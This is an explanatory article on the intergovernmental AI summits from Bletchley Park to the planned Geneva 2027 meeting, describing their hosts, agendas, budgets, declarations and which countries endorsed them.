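# Intergovernmental AI summits: what they cover, who attends, and how they balance opportunity and risk

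## What is an AI summit, and which ones are there?

An intergovernmental AI summit is a meeting about artificial intelligence to which one government invites ministers or heads of government from other countries, usually along with company executives, researchers and civil society groups. The core meeting lasts a day or two. It normally ends with a joint, legally non-binding statement of what the governments agree on.

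The AI summit series has had four meetings since November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Switzerland plans to hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Each host has given its meeting a new name and its final text a new title.

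| Dates | Place | Official title | Host | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit 2023 | United Kingdom | The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea, and online | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Leaders: Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Ministers: Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity |
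| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France | AI Action Summit | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi, India | India–AI Impact Summit 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva, Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Switzerland | None yet |

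The full New Delhi programme ran for five days, but the heading of the declaration gives 18–19 February, and its opening paragraph places the gathering on 19 February, the day the leaders met. Indian officials also use two titles for the same declaration. The one in the table comes from the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), while India's National e-Governance Division uses the other in its notice *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

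The Seoul summit was smaller than the others. *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the think tank CSIS, describes it as a "mini summit" where leaders met by video and only ministers met in person. The Swiss government still counts it as a full summit in the series, since the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) calls Geneva the fifth.

### What an AI summit is not

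The New Delhi summit included a trade fair, the India AI Impact Expo, which ran alongside the diplomatic programme and is easy to confuse with it. A month beforehand, the organisers expected more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries on a site of over 70,000 square metres, according to *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (Press Information Bureau, India, 2026). Exhibitors at a trade fair show what they have built and meet investors, whereas the main business of a summit is invitation-only meetings between governments.

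AI for Good is harder to classify because its full name is the AI for Good Global Summit and government delegations attend, but its main purpose is to show practical uses of AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, runs it. ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) shows that it has sponsors, national pavilions and a price list for passes. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Switzerland will hold the 2027 Geneva summit back-to-back with AI for Good, which may blur the distinction between the two.

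The AI summits have no treaty or permanent office behind them. By contrast, treaty conferences such as the yearly UN climate conferences, known as COPs, begin with governments agreeing a treaty, which sets up a permanent office to organise the meetings. If governments ever want a permanent structure for the AI summits, they will have to build it out of the meetings. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) call this a "reverse" path in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argue that starting this way is cheap and flexible but may make later negotiations more complicated.

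Each summit host puts together its own team, since the series isn't a standing body like the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps its members, staff and budget between meetings. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues warned that records and experience could be lost at every handover, and recommended a small core team that would stay on between summits. Eighteen months later, in August 2026, the host was still doing the work itself. The Swiss government put one of its own ministries in charge of preparing the Geneva summit and gave overall coordination to Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

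### How a summit works

AI summits have no fixed rule for choosing a host. The G7 presidency rotates in a set order, but a country that wants to host an AI summit has to volunteer and be accepted. Switzerland did so publicly. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the government confirmed in January 2026 that it wanted to host the 2027 meeting, had prepared in close contact with India and had the money, but it left the final decision to the summit in New Delhi. Three weeks later, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, made the announcement in New Delhi in the presence of the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Switzerland estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, provided their money does not influence the agenda or the political results.

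The host then decides whom to invite and at what rank. At Bletchley Park, the British government convened ministers from all the participating countries on the first day and a smaller group of leaders on the second. The Seoul summit also had separate meetings for ministers and leaders, but the leaders met first.

Meanwhile officials negotiate the text. Diplomats call a leader's personal representative in these talks a "sherpa". Sherpas prepare the summit so that the president or prime minister does not have to haggle over wording. Two drafts give a rare view of the process. The Council of the European Union, where EU governments meet, sent both to national delegations. The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains the Paris draft, which dates from three days before the summit opened and is complete except for the number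 of participating countries, still given as "XX".

The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft of the New Delhi declaration dated 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. The draft leaves the number of countries blank and uses the placeholders A, B and C for their names. It differs from the final version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) almost only in spelling and grammar. The wording was therefore nearly final before the leaders met, but the list of endorsing countries was still open. Observers expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Since the wording had barely changed, the extra day was probably spent collecting endorsements.

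The leaders' or ministers' session is the part of a summit that the public sees. At Bletchley Park about 150 people took part over the two days, few enough for roundtable discussion. New Delhi was far bigger, and Modi's timetable for 19 February suggests how little of a leader's day goes on joint discussion. It had an opening ceremony in the morning, a tour of the Expo at eleven, the Leaders' Plenary from noon and a roundtable with chief executives at half past five, according to PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026). At the plenary, heads of state, ministers and senior figures from international organisations were to set out their priorities on AI. Modi also planned bilateral meetings with visiting leaders, and such meetings are a major reason heads of government travel to summits of any kind.

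Summits are accompanied by side events. France planned more than 100 for the second day of the Paris summit alone, including a business day at the start-up campus Station F, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit*. Hosts have also begun to spread preparations over months. India organised eight regional conferences between October 2025 and January 2026, and the Swiss are planning a series of consultations called "Road to Geneva".

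A summit ends with a declaration, a joint text to which the host may give another title. Countries and organisations endorse it by agreeing to be listed underneath. It is not legally binding, and its wording reflects that. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023, UK government text) uses "we resolve" and "we encourage" where a treaty would use "shall", and the New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages. Because endorsing a declaration creates so little legal obligation, a country can also sign up long afterwards. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and the New Delhi list grew from 88 names to 92 after that summit had closed.

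International lawyers call promises of this kind "soft law". Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states remain the decisive actors in making them. Companies and charities may attend and speak, but governments set the agenda and negotiate the text. That fits the AI summits well, with one large exception, which is that companies have also made their own promises there. The most important are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, in which AI developers volunteered to manage the most severe risks of their models.

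### The vocabulary

The first summit, at Bletchley Park, was about "frontier AI". The governments there defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems whose abilities could cause harm. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, as the models behind chatbots do. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models of the time, a model at the frontier in November 2023 has since fallen far behind it. Velasco and colleagues use "advanced AI" to mean much the same thing.

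Broad deployment means the wide adoption of AI across countries, industries and public services. It concerns how many people use AI and for what, and the systems need not be powerful. A tool that translates court judgments into local languages, an example often cited by the Indian government, counts as much as the newest chatbot. The New Delhi declaration uses the terms "wide-scale adoption" and "diffusion" for the same idea.

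An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. At Bletchley Park, the British government announced what it called the world's first, to build up testing and research inside the public sector (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). At Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU backed cooperation between such institutes in a statement of intent (reproduced in Australia's Department of Industry, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Several institutes have since changed their names.

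Risk framing presents AI chiefly as a source of harms that governments must understand and limit, while opportunity framing presents it chiefly as a source of growth and public benefit that governments should spread. Official documents on AI nearly always contain both. Natorski finds this pairing of promise and danger in texts from the UN and from the Bletchley summit. The Bletchley Declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and does not mention "catastrophic" harm until its fourth paragraph, although it is known as a document about danger. Readers therefore have to judge a declaration's framing by how much space it gives each side and what the governments undertake to do about it.

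### Before Bletchley Park, and alongside it

Governments were discussing AI together well before 2023. The ITU launched AI for Good in 2017 and has held it every year since. In 2018 France and Canada announced the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), now hosted by the OECD, to support the responsible development of AI. The OECD adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in 2019, and its principles informed those of the G20. All three dealt with AI in general. Policymakers usually discussed AI under the heading of "AI ethics", according to CSIS, and the safety of the most powerful models concerned researchers more than ministers. The G7 had a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI ready by the time the Bletchley Park summit opened, so Velasco and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that no forum apart from the summits concentrates on the most capable systems.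 But the G7 is a small group of rich democracies, while the Bletchley Declaration had the support of both the United States and China.

Many other meetings now cover AI. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, which Swissinfo covered in *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). AI is also on the agenda of the G7 and the G20. UNESCO has its Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, African governments have met at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, and China hosts the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A separate series, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military uses. The AI summit series does not cover them. A footnote to the Paris draft limits the statement to civil applications, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

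## What has each summit covered, and who chose the agenda?

The summits have no agreed scope, except that they leave out military uses. The programme at Bletchley Park dealt mainly with severe risks, meaning very large-scale harms, such as those from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that people can no longer control. Later hosts added jobs, culture, science, public services and access to computing power, and severe risks took up a smaller part of the programme each time. Each host wrote its own programme, and the governments never voted on this change.

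### Bletchley Park: the dangers of frontier AI

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted the first summit to draw attention to the speed and risks of AI development, according to *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026). These cabinet papers on whether Switzerland should host a summit come from its ministry for the environment, transport, energy and communications (UVEK) and its foreign ministry (EDA).

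The British government published the summit's five objectives on 4 September 2023, two months before it began. Four were about making frontier AI safe: agreeing on the risks and the need to act, setting up a process for international cooperation, working out what individual organisations should do, and finding areas for joint research, such as how to test what a model can do. The fifth was to show how safe development would let people around the world benefit from AI.

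The host also supplied much of the reading, so delegates started from an account of the problem that it had largely written. In the last week of October it published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, followed by a guide to safety practices for developers. According to the UK government, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) released their own safety policies on the same day as the guide.

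The first day had eight roundtables in two sets of four. The first set was about risks:

- misuse of frontier AI in ways that threaten public safety
- unpredictable leaps in what models can do
- loss of human control over advanced systems
- the effects of building frontier AI into society, for instance on elections and inequality

In the second set, participants discussed how AI developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should each respond. Three of the four risk roundtables dealt directly with severe risks (misuse, leaps in capability and loss of control), and the UK government reported that participants found these three subjects particularly pressing.

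On the second day a smaller group of leaders, company heads and civil society representatives discussed how to work together. They agreed on a plan for governments to help test new models before release and backed an international scientific report on frontier AI, led by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

Some ideas raised over the two days went much further than anything the governments signed. Several participants thought companies' voluntary promises would eventually need to become law. Another suggestion was that governments should in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, so it would have to pass "gates" before release. Others wanted governments to start testing models during training, or to limit how often a system could fail or surprise its users. There was also a proposal for an infallible off-switch on any AI used in critical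 infrastructure, such as a power grid. Participants also argued about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. These may be easier to misuse, but outsiders can also examine them and use them to develop safety techniques.

Even this summit covered more than severe risks. Participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and many wanted governments to tackle existing harms, such as false information and discrimination, as urgently as severe risks. The host announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support responsible AI in Africa. All of this comes from the chair's summary, which rarely attributes views to particular countries. It is good evidence of what participants discussed, but weak evidence of how much support each idea had.

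### Seoul: safety, innovation and inclusivity

The participants at Bletchley Park had decided to meet every six months, according to CSIS, and South Korea held the next summit roughly on time. The summit kept safety as an aim and added innovation, meaning the conditions for developing and using AI, and inclusivity, meaning who shares in its benefits. Yoon Suk Yeol, then South Korea's president, told the opening session that the summit would "expand the scope of discussion" to include innovation and inclusivity.

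On 21 May 2024 Yoon and Sunak chaired a leaders' session by video with the same governments that had attended Bletchley Park. A small group of company representatives joined them and presented the safety measures their companies had taken since that summit. The next day, the South Korean science ministry and the British technology department jointly hosted a meeting of digital ministers in Seoul. South Korea's foreign ministry held a separate all-day conference, the AI Global Forum, at the same time and place and with mostly the same participants, which makes the summit's programme confusing to reconstruct.

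Severe risks were part of only one of the summit's three formal aims, but they took up more of the summit than that suggests. The leaders' session was largely about what companies had done to make frontier models safe. Bengio's group published the interim version of its scientific report to mark the opening. The AI safety institutes' agreement to cooperate and the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments also came out of this summit. CSIS nevertheless saw some merit in the complaint that the added topics diluted Bletchley Park's unusual focus on the most capable models.

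### Paris: five workstreams

France dropped "safety" from the title and called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Its officials had told CSIS by the spring of 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics. CSIS guessed at the others from a recent remark by President Emmanuel Macron about a "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance, and expected safety to end up as part of governance. The French eventually chose a different list:

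- **Public-interest AI:** data, tools and computing power that public bodies, researchers and charities can use for purposes the market may neglect.
- **The future of work:** the effect of AI on jobs, training and working conditions.
- **Innovation and culture:** support for start-ups and researchers, and the relation between AI developers and the creative industries.
- **Trust in AI:** safety and security, and how to base decisions about them on scientific evidence.
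- **Global governance of AI:** how the many international efforts to set rules could fit together, and how more countries could take part in them.

Each workstream had its own French envoy. Working groups of officials, companies, researchers and associations spent months on proposals before the summit opened in February 2025, so much of the substantive work took place before the leaders arrived. The event began with two days of scientific conferences and a cultural weekend. On 10 February, participants from government, business, research and civil society met for a large forum at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris. The leaders held their session on 11 February.

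The Paris summit covered severe risks in its trust workstream, alongside more ordinary questions of reliability and security. UVEK and EDA contrast Paris sharply with the earlier summits. In their account, it concentrated on the measures needed to use AI in the public interest worldwide, and on presenting France as an innovative technology centre. The main opportunities on the programme included medicine, farming and climate.

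The papers also describe leading participants outbidding one another with investment promises worth hundreds of billions, and highlight a speech in which US vice-president JD Vance said his government would do everything to defend American leadership in AI. Neither the promises nor the speech was part of a workstream. A host can choose the subjects that working groups prepare, but has much less control over what visiting leaders say.

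### New Delhi: Sutras and Chakras

India built its programme around terms from Sanskrit. It chose three "Sutras", or guiding principles, which were People, Planet and Progress. Under them came seven "Chakras", a word that literally means wheels and here meant themes for practical work. The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives their subjects:

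| Theme | What it was for |
|---|---|
| AI resources | Giving more countries and people the means to build and use AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Putting AI to work in the economy and in services |
| Secure and trusted AI | Making systems safe enough to rely on |
| Science | Expanding the use of AI in research |
| Social empowerment | Widening access for people who might otherwise miss out |
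| Human capital | Developing people's skills |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Building robust systems that use less energy |

An international working group prepared each theme. The Tribune describes the seven Chakras as the pillars of the final declaration, so the headings that India, as host, picked for its preparatory work became the headings of a text that dozens of countries later endorsed.

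The secure and trusted AI theme covered severe risks and everyday matters such as whether a hospital or bank can rely on a system. The resilience theme was mainly about efficient and robust technology rather than safety. The other five themes were about spreading AI and its benefits.

The New Delhi summit was also much more public than the earlier ones, because the Expo was open to people outside the diplomacy. Most visitors therefore experienced the summit as an exhibition of products and projects.

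Severe risks have clearly taken up a shrinking share of the summ
programmes, though a count of headings is only a rough measure. They were the subject of three of the four risk roundtables at Bletchley Park, part of one aim out of three in Seoul, part of one workstream out of five in Paris and part of one theme out of seven in New Delhi. Headings don't show how many hours were spent on a subject, and the programmes kept growing. New Delhi, with seven working groups and a trade fair, could have included more discussion of severe risks than the two-day meeting at Bletchley Park while giving them a smaller share of its programme.

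### Why the host decides

The series has no secretariat, charter or fixed membership, so only the host is responsible for writing a programme. According to UVEK and EDA, an informal "troika" has developed in which the previous, current and next hosts stay in contact. This helps with handovers but gives the other two governments no veto.

A host's most visible choice is the summit's title. Some hosts named the theme they wanted to discuss (Safety, Action and Impact), whereas South Korea used only the name of its capital. Switzerland has also used a place name. *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (ThePrint, 2026) reports that Katharina Frey, a senior adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, said "Geneva AI Summit" suited the country's value of neutrality.

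Hosts also choose the date, and the six-month interval agreed at Bletchley Park did not last. Seoul followed after six and a half months, Paris after almost nine and New Delhi after a year, and Geneva will follow after sixteen months. AI models improve a lot in sixteen months, so a working group that starts early may be preparing for systems that are out of date by the time the leaders meet.

The host also chooses how senior the guests are, which indirectly affects the agenda. Presidents and prime ministers bring press coverage and investment announcements, while ministers responsible for AI are more likely to know the subject in detail.

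A summit does not automatically take up what the previous one left unfinished. The participants at Bletchley Park agreed to return to their more ambitious ideas, including legal rules and tests that a model must pass before release, at future "AI Safety Summits" in South Korea and France. France never held a summit under that name, and it was free to build its programme around other subjects because no standing body existed to follow up the agreement.

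A host's freedom to set the agenda has limits. Other governments and companies can stay away, send someone junior or refuse to endorse the final text, so a programme that interests nobody else would be a diplomatic embarrassment. The host also has to deal with its own parliament and finance ministry, as Switzerland has discovered.

### Geneva 2027: an agenda in the making

Swiss cabinet papers document the preparations for Geneva unusually well. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of UVEK, expressed interest in hosting a summit when he was at Bletchley Park, and did so again in Paris. In June 2025 the two ministries asked the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, for a decision because it was time to give India a clear signal. On 25 June the cabinet agreed to aim for a summit in Geneva in 2027.

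UVEK and EDA argued that a summit would display Swiss research, encourage small firms to use AI, and let Switzerland act as a go-between at a time of great-power rivalry. They also said it would help Geneva, where many international organisations have offices, at a time when other cities were competing for international bodies and UN headquarters was trying to move parts of digital policy to New York. The ministries had identified these benefits for Switzerland a year before the government announced the summit's topics.

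#### Ministers and money

Switzerland planned the Geneva summit for ministers rather than heads of state and government because of cost. Geneva regularly holds ministerial conferences, but leaders would have needed extra security, protocol staff and attention, adding several million Swiss francs. UVEK and EDA accepted that a ministerial meeting would attract less notice, but thought the difference would be smaller in Switzerland, which has no powerful presidency, than in a large country with a strong president. They also cited Seoul as a precedent for a ministerial summit, which is only partly right because leaders also met there by video.

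The ministries planned a budget of about 5 million francs for the summit. They estimated that the British summit had cost about 43 million francs and the French one 13 million euros without security, a figure that a later paper gives as roughly 11 million francs. UVEK would contribute 2 million francs and EDA would provide staff and services worth 1.4 million, which left a gap of about 2 million. The cabinet ruled out additional money from the general budget and made the summit conditional on closing the gap. By the time the second paper went to the cabinet, the ministries had promises of 2.5 million francs from cantons, companies, foundations, civil society institutions and universities.

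By August 2026 the Swiss Federal Council had raised its estimate to about 6 million francs. It also ruled that sponsors must not influence the agenda, which is understandable because the companies interested in supporting the summit included Swisscom and IBM, both of which sell AI services. The organisers had also decided to treat all interested sponsors equally, to require a sufficient link with Switzerland and to look for Swiss donors first. These precautions reduce the risk that one company buys special treatment, but they do less to prevent organisers from favouring subjects that sponsors are happy to be associated with.

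The low budget also explains the timing. UVEK and EDA wanted to hold the summit directly before or after AI for Good, which attracts more than 5,000 people to Geneva. This would save the most money, because many of the relevant people would already be in town and AI for Good could supply the surrounding programme that the Swiss budget could not cover. A good part of what visitors see in Geneva may therefore come from AI for Good, whatever the ministers discuss in their own session.

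#### Two priorities and a motto

Switzerland asked early for ideas for the 2027 Geneva summit. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 55 written submissions, 52 of which substantively answered the questions. Contributors took part on the understanding that comments would not be attributed to them by name. The report was meant to inform the planning and was not presented as a representative survey.

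In July 2026, Rösti announced the Geneva summit's dates and two priorities: treating AI as "a driver of prosperity and progress for all", and promoting its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. He also wanted to emphasise the participation of developing countries and connect rule-making more closely with science and practical applications, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

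In August the Swiss Federal Council added the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, as its delegate to carry out objectives it had already defined. She can still do a lot within them, because her task includes attracting prominent participants and suggesting initiatives, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the framework is meant to stay open to new developments.

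Safety was one of seven themes and "safe use" is now one of two priorities, but this does not show that safety has a larger share of the agenda, because "safe use" is broad. It could cover both a rule on how a tax office uses a chatbot and a test for whether a frontier model can help make a weapon, and the government did not say how much attention either should get.

Rösti's remarks point towards the first priority. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that in September the minister described the main goal as showing that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects. He saw demonstrating innovation as mainly a task for business and researchers, and trust as a task for governments. According to Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, he favoured minimal regulation and thought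 that the UN should propose basic rules and the industry should introduce a scheme to certify companies with good practices.

#### Parliament asks for more

On 2 October 2026, members of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, publicly asked for a more ambitious AI summit in Geneva in 2027. They came from all six parliamentary groups, which is rare. They argued that being a good host was not enough and wanted the government to put global AI risks at the centre, provide more resources and commit to results that others could check, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*.

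The politicians also objected to the size of the event. The government had so far set aside 5.4 million francs for a meeting of ministers, but they wanted heads of state and the chief executives of large technology firms to attend, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*. Inviting them would reverse the decision to limit the event to ministers, which had kept the budget low.

The government has since responded differently to two demands. One was a motion by Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and fourteen colleagues, calling on the government to use the Geneva summit to start an international process towards a legally binding agreement on severe risks from highly capable AI. The government shares part of the concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

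Six days later the government said it was willing to accept the cross-party motions. These ask it to work in Geneva towards internationally coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, based on what the models can do and what effects they have. The motions also ask for more help for Swiss technical infrastructure and for support for an international network that would provide shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. The government gave no reasons, as cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* notes.

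The answers most likely differ because minimum standards and a binding agreement would take different legal forms. Governments can agree to minimum standards voluntarily, as they have to everything else at these summits, but a binding agreement would require treaty negotiations that Switzerland could start but not control. Voluntary standards are also easier to reconcile with Rösti's preference for light regulation.

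Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament and one of the politicians behind the cross-party motions, thinks the government hesitated at first but has since become more ambitious. In a late November column for Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, he calls for the Geneva summit to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. He also wants independent testing, since developers now largely check their own models. Andrey is arguing for his own motion, so his account of the government's change of heart calls for some caution, but the government's formal support for the motion is on record.

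The motion binds the government only if the National Council, which votes next, also passes it. The parliamentary timetable is tight, with little more than six months left before the summit, but the government can act on a demand it supports without waiting for the final vote. If it does, addressing severe risks will again be an explicit aim of the host, which it was not in the August plan.

#### The road to Geneva, and to the Emirates

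The preparatory events suggest what else might reach the programme. Organisers can apply to have a conference recognised as part of the "Road to Geneva". One such event, held near Lausanne on 10 November, was about AI sovereignty, meaning how far a country can use AI without depending on systems that foreigners control. The announcement, C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), attributes the urgency to export controls on American frontier models and unpredictable costs, both from early 2026.

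Another was a roundtable in Bengaluru, India, on 1 December, where Indian and Swiss officials and researchers discussed shared computing power, secure data exchange and energy-efficient data centres, according to Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build*. These topics are close to the themes of the New Delhi summit, and the office of the Indian government's chief scientific adviser helped to organise the meeting, so the previous host can evidently still influence the next agenda when it makes the effort.

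Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, had promised such continuity during a state visit to India in October. The Tribune reports that he also said the Swiss were still refining the summit's thematic focus. As of early December 2026, the two priorities are therefore settled, but the detailed programme is not.

Parmelin has also said that Switzerland looks forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). If the informal pattern continues, the current troika consists of India, Switzerland and the Emirates. The Emirati government can then watch the Swiss preparations closely before choosing the title, guests and topics for its own summit.

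## Who attends, who signs and who is left out?

Reports about AI summits often mix up four groups: the people invited, those who attend, the officials who negotiate the declaration, and the governments that endorse it. The negotiators are far fewer than the attendees, and they agree on the wording mostly before the summit opens. A government can endorse the declaration without having sent anyone senior. A statement such as "100 countries took part" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which group it refers to.

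| Summit | Who could come | Who came | Endorsers at first | Endorsers at the latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Invited guests | About 150 people | 28 countries and the EU | 29 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, leaders' session, 2024 | Invited guests | Leaders, by video | 10 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, ministers' session, 2024 | Invited guests | Ministers, in person | 27 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU |
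| Paris, 2025 | Invited guests at the main summit | More than 1,000 people, from over 100 countries | 57 countries (announced as 58) and various organisations | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Invited guests at the leaders' sessions, the public at most other events | About 600,000 visitors, and delegations from more than 100 countries | 86 countries and 2 organisations | 90 countries, the EU and the UN agricultural fund IFAD |

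The attendance figures are hard to compare. Estimates differ even for Bletchley Park, which was a closed meeting. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance there at 100 rather than 150. The New Delhi figure covers six days at a site with a trade fair, and may count people once for each day they came. The Indian government supplied that figure, as well as the figure of more than 900,000 online views in LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Landmark Global Declarations* (2026).

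"More than 100 countries" has meant different things at different summits. The figure in the Paris statement covers the home countries of all participants, including researchers and business people, so a country could be counted without its government sending anyone. India counted delegations. A spokesman for its foreign ministry said 20 world leaders came and another 45 delegations were at ministerial level, according to New Kerala's *India AI Summit 2026 Hailed as Grand Success, Showcases Global Leadership* (2026). That would leave about 35 of the 100 countries with neither a leader nor a minister there.

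### Counting the endorsements

Every government that attended the Bletchley Park summit also formally endorsed its declaration, which ends with a list of "the countries represented". New Zealand, which joined in October 2024, is the only addition.

Seoul produced two lists of countries because leaders and ministers issued separate texts. The leaders' declaration names only the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU, though others may have joined the leaders' video session. The ministers' statement, which Australia's Department of Industry reproduces alongside the declaration, lists 27 countries and the EU. The 27 include all of the 28 original Bletchley Park countries except Brazil, China and Ireland, plus two new ones, Mexico and New Zealand.

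Counts of the Paris signatories differ. The French presidency announced 58 countries on the day, but the first version of the list includes Estonia twice, at numbers 15 and 16, so it named only 57. The corrected version removes the duplicate and adds Cambodia, which brings the total to 58. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) both have the corrected version. The presidency had said that more countries might still sign in the hours after the event, and some evidently did. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a later total of 63, including 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

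The first Paris list also had thirteen names that later disappeared. They included the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, a European consumer organisation, two French research institutions and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. A private company was therefore briefly listed as a signatory of the same statement as China and India. The corrected list is headed "signatory countries", and the only organisations left on it are the EU and the African Union Commission.

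India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 21 February that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed the New Delhi Declaration, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Many reports, including Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), shortened this to "88 countries". IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February. One more country had joined by 2 March. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 90 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN agency that finances farming in poor rural areas.

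### Who dropped out

Nigeria and Türkiye are the only original Bletchley Park countries missing from the New Delhi list. A government may be missing because it objected to the text, but it may also have missed the deadline or never got round to signing. Nigeria's absence is more surprising because it had endorsed the Paris statement and was a founding member of the public-interest AI platform launched there. Türkiye is also missing from the 58-country Paris list.

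Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay, the Vatican and the African Union Commission endorsed the Paris text but not the New Delhi one. Five of those seven countries belong to the Global Majority, whose interests the New Delhi summit was supposed to promote. The New Delhi list is still much longer, with 39 countries that were not among the 58 in Paris, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar.

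The growth between Bletchley Park and Paris was mostly European. Of the 36 countries on the corrected Paris list that had not been at Bletchley Park, 21 were members of the EU, which had already endorsed the first declaration as a body. The New Delhi list had a much wider geographic spread. The number of African countries rose from three at Bletchley Park to seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi, and the number from Latin America and the Caribbean rose from two to four to thirteen.

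Nineteen countries and the EU have endorsed a text from every summit, if New Zealand's late signature counts. They include India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, Chile, the United Arab Emirates and most rich democracies. The United States, the United Kingdom and China are not among them.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

| Text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
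| Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Absent |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Endorsed | Endorsed | Absent |
| Paris statement | Refused | Refused | Endorsed |
| New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China's endorsement was the main diplomatic success of Bletchley Park, but China took part only on the first day. On the second day, a smaller group agreed on a testing plan. The Seoul leaders built on that plan, and an annex to their declaration refers to the second day's statement on safety testing. The leaders on the Seoul list all represented American allies or close partners, so China's absence was unsurprising.

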